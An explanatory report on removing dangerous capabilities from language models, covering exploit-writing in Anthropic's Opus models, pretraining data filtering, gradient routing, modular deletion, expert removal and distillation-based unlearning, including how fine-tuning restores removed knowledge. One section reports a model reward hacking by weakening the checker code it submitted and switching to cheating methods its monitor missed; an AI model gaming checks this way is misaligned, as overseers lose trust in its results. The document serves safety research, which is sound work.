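Opus 5 writes fewer exploits than Mythos 5, but this does not establish that the difference arose because Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training. The models differ in other ways that the comparison does not control for. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Opus 5's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Opus 5 may well be a smaller model, since it costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. The scores also do not show whether Mythos 5 had the cyber training that Opus 5 lacked.

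Some of the evidence suggests that leaving out cyber tasks affected cyber ability specifically. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5 on several tests of coding and office work, so a general lack of ability does not obviously explain its weakness at exploits. But Anthropic also found Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 at biology research, particularly in long tasks that a model carries out by itself, and did not attribute that gap to missing training. Mowshowitz notes in his review of the Opus 5 system card that on ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into exploits, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six. Missing cyber practice could explain this pattern, but so could a general weakness at long, difficult tasks.

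The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 supports the firmer conclusion that a model can become much better at writing exploits even when its developer avoids teaching it to. Anthropic left cyber tasks out of the training of both models, which also differ in other ways, yet the share of Firefox trials with a complete exploit rose from 8.8% for Opus 4.8 to 52.4% for Opus 5. Both models may still have read about exploits in pretraining or practised related skills in programming tasks.

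Whatever caused Opus 5's weakness on cyber tasks, it did not last long in Anthropic's Opus series. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Opus 5.5 followed on September 22, two months after the release of Opus 5, and met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reported. Either general improvement closed the gap while Anthropic again avoided cyber tasks in training, or Anthropic included them and that training quickly closed it.

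### Whether a developer can leave the skill out

The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in its cyber tests. According to the news site The Decoder, the Institute thinks cyber skills increasingly emerge without dedicated training, as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without help.

Training that improves a model's debugging will tend to improve its ability to find security flaws. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to find it, understand how it arises and often write an input that triggers it, and an attacker begins with the same steps. A developer therefore cannot remove this ability by deleting tasks labelled as cybersecurity. Anthropic still relied on classifiers to stop Opus 5's public users from generating exploits.

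The later steps of an attack are easier to separate from ordinary programming. Few customers need a model that can take control of a browser through a memory error, so a developer could leave out practice at this with little commercial loss. The Opus 5 results are compatible with the idea that leaving it out helps. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss suggests that it would remove little capability, since dedicated cyber training raised that model's scores only slightly and general weaknesses caused most of its failures. If such training does add a lot, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do it later.

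A model that is already an excellent programmer might need little extra training to learn the skill later. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and Opus 5 already completed more than half of the Firefox exploits. Even Opus 4.7 succeeded in three of 250 trials (1.2%). Leaving out the training can therefore meet the definition of removal, since the model has never practised the skill, and still give weak protection once someone else has the weights.

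A developer with saved checkpoints could measure how much leaving out cyber tasks reduces a model's ability to write exploits, and how much training would restore it. It would continue training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with cyber tasks and one with an equal amount of other programming work, then compare their scores on exploits and on ordinary coding. Next, it would train the second copy on cyber tasks until it matched the first at writing exploits, and record how much training that took. If the second copy initially wrote far fewer exploits but caught up quickly, leaving out the tasks would be useful for a hosted model that customers cannot fine-tune, but not for an open-weight model, because users could easily restore the skill.

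## Retraining from the start on filtered data

Leaving tasks out of the last stages of training does little to remove knowledge the model learned throughout pretraining. To keep that knowledge out, a developer has to remove the dangerous text from the corpus and train a new model from scratch. This is the slowest and most expensive response to a late finding, but it comes closest to removing the knowledge, because the new model is never trained on most of the dangerous material.

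### Cheap filtering, expensive retraining

The developer first scores every document in the corpus for how likely it is to contain dangerous material, using a list of suspicious words, a classifier or both. It then sets a cut-off and removes every document that scores above it, or cuts out only the dangerous passages. It can add other text so that the new run is as long as the old one. It must then repeat pretraining, post-training and the safety tests.

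O'Brien and colleagues trained small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. The filter that used the most computation needed 0.83% as much as training a model, and running it took about a day and a half on 80 processors. Training one model took about five days on 128 processors, or 15,632 processor-hours. All the project's pretraining ran under a computing contract worth $476,000. A training run with 1,000 times as much computation would take about a month on 20,000 of the same processors, and a developer who found a dangerous capability late would be doing such a run for the second time.

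Filtering only the rest of a training run saves money but gives up most of the benefit. Rathi and Radford started filtering at different points in the training of models with up to 521 million parameters. They found that leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective. A developer that resumed from a checkpoint 40% of the way through training and filtered the remaining data could expect a similar loss.

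The developer can offer the unfiltered model to vetted users while the filtered one trains. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar split for developers that start with a filtered model. These developers could train the filtered model on the missing material to make the fully capable version.

### Filtering hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the scientific papers that serve as forget data for WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from the papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 that were more typical of hazardous biology than of biology in general. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The strong version of the filter removed the rest. The weak version also removed them for most of the training, but in the final stage, which used more scientific text,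 a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless.

The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models went through the remaining data slightly more than once. They also had to fix the test, because a model could do well without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version, they never showed the model the options together and checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% in both versions.

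| Filter | Documents removed, main stage / final stage | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 8.4% / 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 8.4% / 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the test didn't show them the answer options. When it did, they kept roughly half of their lead over guessing, though some of that may be skill at multiple-choice tests. General ability hardly changed, and the weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test. But the finding that filtering did no harm applies only to subjects outside biology. A filter that removes one document in twelve for containing words such as "coronaviruses" or "inactivated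 vaccine" also removes a lot of ordinary medicine.

Fine-tuning was a much harder test. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the hazardous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. By contrast, in the unlearning tests by Che and colleagues, 16 steps restored most of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models' scores, since they had little hidden knowledge to restore.

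The researchers also tried fine-tuning on 80,000 of the documents that the classifier had rated most hazardous. This restored less of the dangerous capability than fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the WMDP papers, though someone with everything the filter had removed could probably restore more.

O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 305 million tokens as a large amount. Anyone equipped to fine-tune a model for 100 steps can run a few thousand more. They think obtaining good training data is the more serious obstacle, because it takes money and expertise, and real weapons material would be harder to collect than WMDP's fairly harmless papers. That obstacle is smaller for a group that already has experts, and it disappears for everyone once somebody publishes a suitable dataset or a retrained copy of the model.

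### When the prompt contains the dangerous facts

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, even though they had not learned the facts in training.

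Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models largely stopped them from answering, even when they were given the abstract. The combination also withstood attacks better overall than either safeguard alone. But it failed, as did every other defence tested, when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, which someone who downloads an open-weight model can also do.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. The danger may be limited, because a person who has found the right paper can read it without help. That argument was stronger when models mainly answered questions. A model that works as an agent can search for papers, read hundreds of them and explain the relevant parts to an amateur. But the test questions only required a model to find an answer in a short passage, so they don't show how well a model with little background in virology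 could combine many papers into a working plan.

The developer of a hosted model has more ways to respond. It can run classifiers on requests, answers and the documents that the model retrieves. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give a classifier more text in which to detect the task.

### Anthropic's test on weapons knowledge

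In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to filter out a wider range of dangerous information, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models in a pair saw the same number of examples.

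At the cut-off they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a reduction of 33%, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

Scores on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and harmless chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. By the same calculation, the two filters in the table above cut the margin over random guessing by 42% and 50% when the questions included answer options. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but both teams removed a substantial part of the tested knowledge, and a substantial part remained.

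The unfiltered model in Anthropic's experiment scored less than nine points above chance, so it had little dangerous knowledge for filtering to remove. A drop of 2.9 points in such a weak model is poor evidence of how filtering would affect a model that can help an expert. Chen and colleagues also did not fine-tune the filtered models, and left open how much of the knowledge fine-tuning would restore.

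For a developer in a hurry, their most useful result is about which classifier to use. They compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, using test text that language models had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned everything with the small model and tried having Sonnet recheck what it flagged. The small model worked better without that second check. With it, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than the one trained on unfiltered data.

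Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the classifier test. A developer therefore can't choose a filter by classifier scores alone. It also has to train small models on the filtered data and test what they have learned, which adds to the delay.

### Filtering words within a document

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses dangerous text. Rathi and Radford found both problems when they filtered medical knowledge, their stand-in for a dangerous subject, from a collection of educational web pages. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. About 77% of all pages contained some medical tokens, so many of the pages it didn't flag contained them too.

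They therefore filtered individual tokens. To get examples for training a small classifier, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, and marked tokens that strongly activated medical features. They extended each mark to neighbouring tokens so that it covered a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", not just the last word. They then trained the classifier on these examples and ran it on the whole corpus.

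They tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In token removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the word. Removal made sentences less coherent but worked better.

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the researchers calculated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. It would need about 1/7,000 of the computation they had used to match token removal, and about 1/30 to match document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models. Token removal slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep, but not in other sciences or the humanities.

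Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the filtered models with one that had undergone RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal activity. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model. The model with loss masking needed three times as many, and the one with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

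A filtered model may also fail to recognise questions about the missing subject well enough to refuse them. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer that retrains after filtering out whole documents may therefore need to put more work into refusal training.

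### Training against the removed documents

Developers can also use the dangerous documents they filter out, by training the model to predict them badly. Glarou and Jaggi do this in their method, DETER. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the highest-scoring ones, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens. While pretraining on the rest, they regularly interrupted the run for a step of gradient ascent (training in reverse) on the most medical of the removed documents, which amounted to 5% of the corpus.

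In the main experiments, each cycle consisted of 50 ordinary steps and one step of gradient ascent. The ascent step used a learning rate three to five times the ordinary one, so it changed the weights more. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation for pretraining.

The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict held-out medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For the RMU column, the researchers trained a model on filtered documents and then applied RMU to the finished model.

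| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to about 20-fold in the largest. The largest DETER model predicted ordinary web text almost as well as the model trained on unfiltered data, but it did somewhat worse on biology questions than the model trained with filtering alone.

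DETER's effect depended mostly on the timing of the gradient ascent. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to a finished model with 521 million parameters, using the same removed documents. That model needed about 5% more fine-tuning than the model with filtering alone, whereas a model trained with DETER needed 13.5 times as much as the filtering-only model. This may be because ordinary pretraining steps repair the general damage after each step of ascent, so the developer can repeat the ascent on the medical text many times without ruining the model.

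One side experiment shows how misleading a treated model's initial score can be. DETER normally keeps separate optimizer records for the ordinary and ascent steps. When the researchers made the two share records in their smallest model, the loss on medical text rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, and the model's predictions of biology text became far worse. But nearly all the extra loss on medical text disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model took no longer to recover than the one with separate records.

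A developer that finds a dangerous capability in the middle of pretraining could try adding ascent steps to the rest of the run instead of retraining, but nobody has shown that this works at a useful scale. In runs where the data was filtered from the first step, Glarou and Jaggi found that starting the ascent steps 60% of the way through pretraining gave slightly more protection than starting them at the beginning, though it did more harm to biology in most cases. They also tried a late start on unfiltered data, using only their smallest model. Medical knowledge became harder to regain, but general ability suffered considerably more than it did with filtering and ascent steps combined, for the same protection. They suspect that a larger model might have room to keep the medical knowledge despite the ascent steps.

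### Why the studies seem to disagree about RMU

The two medical studies appear to contradict each other. Rathi and Radford found that document filtering withstood about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as RMU, but in the last row of the table, RMU withstood about 1.5 times as much as document filtering.

The difference arises because the two teams applied RMU to different kinds of model. Rathi and Radford used it as an alternative to filtering, on a model trained on unfiltered data. Glarou and Jaggi used it on a model trained with most of the medical text filtered out, so they compared filtering alone with filtering plus RMU. Together, the results suggest that filtering is more effective than RMU, and that adding RMU to a filtered model helps a little. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that circuit breakers added protection to a filtered model.

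A developer who finds a dangerous capability late has an unfiltered model and must choose between treating it and replacing it, so Rathi and Radford's comparison is the relevant one. The table's figure of 0.15 million tokens is not an estimate of what RMU would achieve on that model.

### Why 305 million tokens and 0.10 million can both be right

The studies also seem to disagree about how much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering. In one, a filtered model had not caught up after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, while in another, a filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens. The models differ in size and subject, but the results probably differ mainly because the studies tested whether the models could recover different things.

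O'Brien and colleagues measured how often a model correctly answered hard questions about hazardous biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers. Much of that text is ordinary English in a scientific style, which a model can pick up quickly from a few papers. The target was also easy to reach, because filtering had raised the largest model's loss on medical papers by only 0.21 and the unfiltered model that set the target had not been fine-tuned on such papers.

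Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. They fine-tuned their filtered model with 521 million parameters until it matched the unfiltered one on medical papers, then tested it on medical questions. Its loss on the correct answers was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.37 before the fine-tuning. It had learned to predict the papers without getting any better at the questions. The figure of 0.10 million tokens is therefore a poor estimate of how many tokens it takes to teach a filtered model medicine, and the true number is probably much higher.

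The same caution applies to DETER's 2.09 million tokens. The ratio between the two figures is more informative because both come from the same test. But DETER's advantage may not fully carry over to medical questions, where the model with token removal caught up with the DETER model after longer fine-tuning.

Comparisons within a single study are safer. Filtering withstood 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as RMU in Rathi and Radford's test, about 6.5 times as much in the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, and more than ten times as much as the circuit breakers tested by O'Brien and colleagues. The advantage varies widely, but filtering did better than treating a finished model in each comparison.

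### Documents that the filter gets wrong

Every filter misses some dangerous documents and removes some harmless ones. Glarou and Jaggi tested their filter for medical documents on a sample with known labels. The cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of error would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. They chose a stricter cut-off that removed 99% of them, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical.

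The word list used to detect hazardous biology involved a similar trade-off. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant.

Developers have good reason to accept such losses. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter cut-off compensated for a weak classifier, as long as the model was large enough to learn the harmless subjects from the remaining data. But the stricter cut-off also made the models worse in all areas, which is harder to accept for a product that must compete with unfiltered ones.

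Labeling errors can do more harm with DETER than with an ordinary filter. If a harmless document is wrongly marked for removal, an ordinary filter only leaves it out of training, but DETER may train the model against it. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used a stricter standard to choose documents for the ascent steps, and 94% of the documents in those steps were medical.

Missed documents may matter more as models grow. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but they warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that the filter misses. They point to an early sign of this in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training text.

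### Skills that no particular text teaches

The successful experiments all concern factual subjects. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for such knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, unlike general tendencies such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

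Writing exploits probably falls between the two. It depends partly on specialised facts that a filter could find, such as how a particular browser manages memory, and partly on general programming skill, which let Opus 5 become good at exploits without deliberate cyber training. Removing security articles from the training data might therefore do little, and removing all the code would ruin the product. None of the four studies tried to filter out cyber skills.

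Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related weakness in their method. Their classifier identifies text about a subject, but the text that most improves a capability may not mention that subject. In principle, a developer could instead measure how much each document contributes to the capability and remove those that contribute most. Rathi and Radford leave this to future work.

A developer would normally try a filter on small models before paying for a full training run. That works for facts, because even a small model can be tested on them. Rathi and Radford used medicine as their test case because they could not afford models large enough to display a dangerous capability, and a company's trial models would also be too small. A small model can't write a browser exploit with or without the filter. For a skill that appears only in large models, the developer would find out whether the filter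 had worked only after spending most of the cost of a full run again.

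## Deleting part of the network or copying the model without the capability

Researchers have looked for ways to match the durability of filtered retraining without repeating the whole training run. A developer can arrange the network before training so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part, which the developer can later delete. A developer that did not prepare for this can make the finished model unlearn the capability and then train another network to copy that model's answers.

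### Reserving weights for dangerous text

When a model trains on a text, the training program calculates a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. The program normally then changes all the weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. With a mask of zeros and ones, a developer can let text about viruses change only the weights reserved for that subject.

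The original version masked gradients as they passed back through some of the layers. Shilov and colleagues say this disrupted training by altering the gradients of other weights too, and that it still let some of the unwanted knowledge into the rest of the network. Their December 2025 version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), calculates all gradients normally and then sets those of the unreserved weights to zero.

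They tried SGTM on a model with 254 million parameters that learned from English Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. The articles fell into three groups:

- Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights, although the model used the whole network to predict them.
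- For a random tenth of the other articles, the program set the reserved weights to zero, so the model had to learn to work without them.
- The remaining articles went through ordinary training and could change any weight.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero for good.

### Why unlabelled text changes the same weights

The articles used for ordinary training still contained some biology, because an article on medicine or chemistry can explain how cells work. If a filter misses such text, the model learns from it in full. With SGTM, much of what the model learns from missed text still goes into the reserved weights. Once labelled examples have made those weights good at a subject, the model relies on them for similar text, so training on that text changes them most. Researchers call this absorption.

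Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, so the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without any mask. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. The share that leaked into the rest of the network was higher in smaller models, but in the largest one tested, with 64 million parameters, it was at most 2%, even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

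Spanish and English are unusually easy to tell apart because they share few words. Absorption may be weaker for a paper on vaccine design, which uses the same vocabulary as a paper on making a virus more dangerous.

### How long the biology took to relearn

To test whether the knowledge was gone, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other articles. They counted the training steps until each model matched an ordinarily trained model at predicting biology articles.

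| Treatment | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

The SGTM model took seven times as long to relearn biology as the model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal activity. It took as long as the model trained with the stricter filter. However, SGTM had made the model slightly worse in general, and a weaker model may relearn more slowly for that reason alone. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a similar level of general ability. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained without biology articles. But its biology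 loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had left some of the knowledge easy to recover.

The loss of general knowledge was equivalent to training the model with 5 or 6% less computation. In subjects near biology (medicine, chemistry and the environment), the loss was equivalent to 38% less computation, compared with 7% less for the weaker filter and 67% less for the stricter one.

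A developer could offer vetted biologists the model as it was before deletion, but in the main set-up that model was weak at biology because the reserved weights were too few to learn the subject well. It did only as well at biology as an ordinary model with 85% less computation. Reserving more neurons and masking fewer weights reduced the equivalent loss of computation to 30%, but deletion then removed somewhat less of the capability.

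### Separate modules for several subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a group of neurons, called a module, to every layer for each subject. Text on virology always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the general weights. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A developer could get 16 versions of the model from one training run by switching the four modules on or off, while filtering would take a separate run for each version.

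When every text had a label, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. When half the texts had no label, GRAM worked better than filtering. With its modules off, the GRAM model predicted text on the unwanted subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through. This is the absorption that Shilov and colleagues measured, here with realistic subjects.

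The results held across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and deletion removed relatively more from the larger models. But the relearning test used only about half a million tokens for each subject, less than 1% of what it took to restore biology in the Wikipedia experiment. Roland and colleagues expect that more tokens would restore part of the knowledge, as they do after filtering. They also do not know how post-training would affect the separation, and reinforcement learning could rebuild the missing skill in the general weights. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, states in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

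### Adding a removable part before post-training

A developer that has finished pretraining can still prepare to remove unwanted behavior the model learns afterwards. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of neurons to a pretrained model at the start of reinforcement learning, one to keep and one to delete. An automatic monitor flagged attempts in which the model cheated, and training on those attempts could change only the neurons meant for deletion. Training on other attempts changed both sets.

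They tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles in which the model also submitted the code that checked its answer, so it could cheat by weakening the check. The monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped cheating that way and used another method in about 26% of cases. With the removable neurons, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after they deleted those neurons. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before the training.

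The experiments dealt with bad conduct, not dangerous knowledge. In principle, a developer could use the same arrangement when training a model on security tasks late in development, so that skill at writing exploits collects in neurons it can delete. Ordinary programming tasks appear to have taught this skill to Anthropic's Opus models, so the developer would have to show that such tasks don't teach it to the rest of the network.

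### Deleting or editing existing parts

If a finished model was not designed to make the capability removable, the developer has to find the parts that produce it, then either delete them (called pruning) or edit their weights. Mixture-of-experts models are already divided into many separate sub-networks, called experts, which could be pruned individually. But Roland and colleagues note that ordinary experts do not reliably specialize by subject. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that choosing the experts that dangerous text uses most tends to pick general-purpose ones, which are active on all text. They instead looked for experts that dangerous text used more than general text did, but report that switching those off entirely would severely damage the model's general ability.

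Deleting the wrong parts may have almost no effect. When Jin and colleagues removed eight randomly chosen experts from each layer of a model with more than 250 per layer, its accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biology questions fell from 79.4% to 78.9%. A network can also compensate for deleted parts. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lists this plasticity among earlier researchers' explanations for why unlearned capabilities return quickly.

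Editing individual weights has the same problem. In the LACUNA experiments, leading unlearning methods were little better than chance at choosing which weights to edit. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) suggests that a rise in loss on the retain data is a practical sign that an edit has hit the wrong target. In its 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning, unlearning that happened before this loss rose by 0.1% mostly survived, while fine-tuning usually reversed any that came later. A developer could therefore stop as soon as the model gets worse at predicting harmless text, though it might have to stop before it has removed enough of the capability.

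*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a way to choose units by experiment. The developer trains the model briefly on the forbidden subject and records which units become more active. It then pushes the inputs of those units far below zero, where they produce little or no output and pass back almost no gradient. Later fine-tuning can hardly change them, so the capability should be harder to regain by that route. This is a form of tamper resistance and does not show that the rest of the network has lost the knowledge.

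### Moving knowledge into new experts

Jin and colleagues try to avoid the search by creating parts that are safe to delete. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to every layer of a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each starts as a copy of an existing expert that the model uses more for dangerous text than for general text, and the developer scales down the original to weaken what it holds. The developer then trains the model further, updating only the new experts on dangerous text and only the old experts on general text, with the new ones switched off. The old experts get no further training on the dangerous subject and gradually lose some of their knowledge of it.

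For hazardous biology, this took between 209 and 273 million tokens of training, a tiny fraction of the amount used in pretraining. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to what remains. The table gives percentage accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The last three columns show the results after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instruction data, from which the researchers had removed life sciences material.

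| Model | Original | New experts deleted | Deleted, then RMU | Fine-tuned with the new experts, then deleted | Fine-tuned after deletion and RMU | RMU alone, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters) | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 78.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 71.5 |

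Deletion alone left most of the knowledge in the model, so the low scores before fine-tuning are due in large part to RMU. Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth column of results, where the final accuracy is at least 19.5 points lower than with any of the compared unlearning methods that left the model usable. In that test, the developer kept the new experts attached during fine-tuning so that they would absorb whatever the model relearned, then deleted them. This approach suits a company that does its own post-training before release.

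Someone who downloads the model does not have the deleted experts and can only fine-tune what is left. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions alone restored between half and two thirds of the lost accuracy (fifth column), and fine-tuning on biology papers would probably restore more. REX therefore suppresses the knowledge better than RMU does but, judged by a relearning test, does not remove it.

The treated models also scored four to six points lower on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, before the fine-tuning. Most of the loss came from ten biology and health subjects. A developer could offer vetted users the version with the new experts attached. Attaching them brought Qwen's hazardous-biology accuracy back to 80.8%.

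### Training a new network on the model's answers

Distillation avoids the question of where the knowledge is, because it leaves the old weights behind. A new network, the student, learns to predict text as an existing model, the teacher, does. At each point in a text, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

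loss = sum over all tokens v of p_teacher(v) × log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

Suppose there are three possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the untrained student gives each one third. The loss is about 0.30, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Lee and colleagues argue that a student copies only what affects these probabilities. A teacher that has gone through unlearning may still hold the dangerous knowledge in its weights, but the student can't learn that knowledge if it no longer affects the teacher's predictions.

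The researchers tested the argument with a small model of 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. They then trained this bilingual model to imitate one that had learned only English, until the two made almost the same predictions on both English and Korean text. No real unlearning method could do this well, since developers don't have a perfect example to imitate. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean, it relearned the language quickly. A new network that had been trained to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model itself. The bilingual model and the new network had behaved alike before fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what was left in the bilingual model's weights.

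The researchers then replaced the perfect teacher with models unlearned by three ordinary methods: gradient ascent with retain data, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains a model to treat all next tokens in forget data as equally likely. They also added a second task, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Students consistently relearned more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

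The arithmetic task is useful because it tests the removal of a skill, which most unlearning experiments do not cover. It also shows that a student's resistance to relearning depends on its teacher. After MaxEnt, the teacher got 80% of the addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. After RMU, it got 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

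A developer needs far fewer labels for this than for filtering, which requires classifying the whole corpus. Lee and colleagues used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the student models learned from unlabelled text. But Korean made up half of the training data in their experiment, whereas dangerous biology is a small and poorly defined part of a real corpus.

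### Copying into a partly erased network

Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model and repair it by distillation. They call the method UNDO and set each weight of the student to

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a random number of −0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.06 × 0.20, or 0.188. The student starts as an exact copy when α is 0, and from scratch when α and β are both 1. The researchers distilled until the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the capabilities it should keep, or had gone through the pretraining data once.

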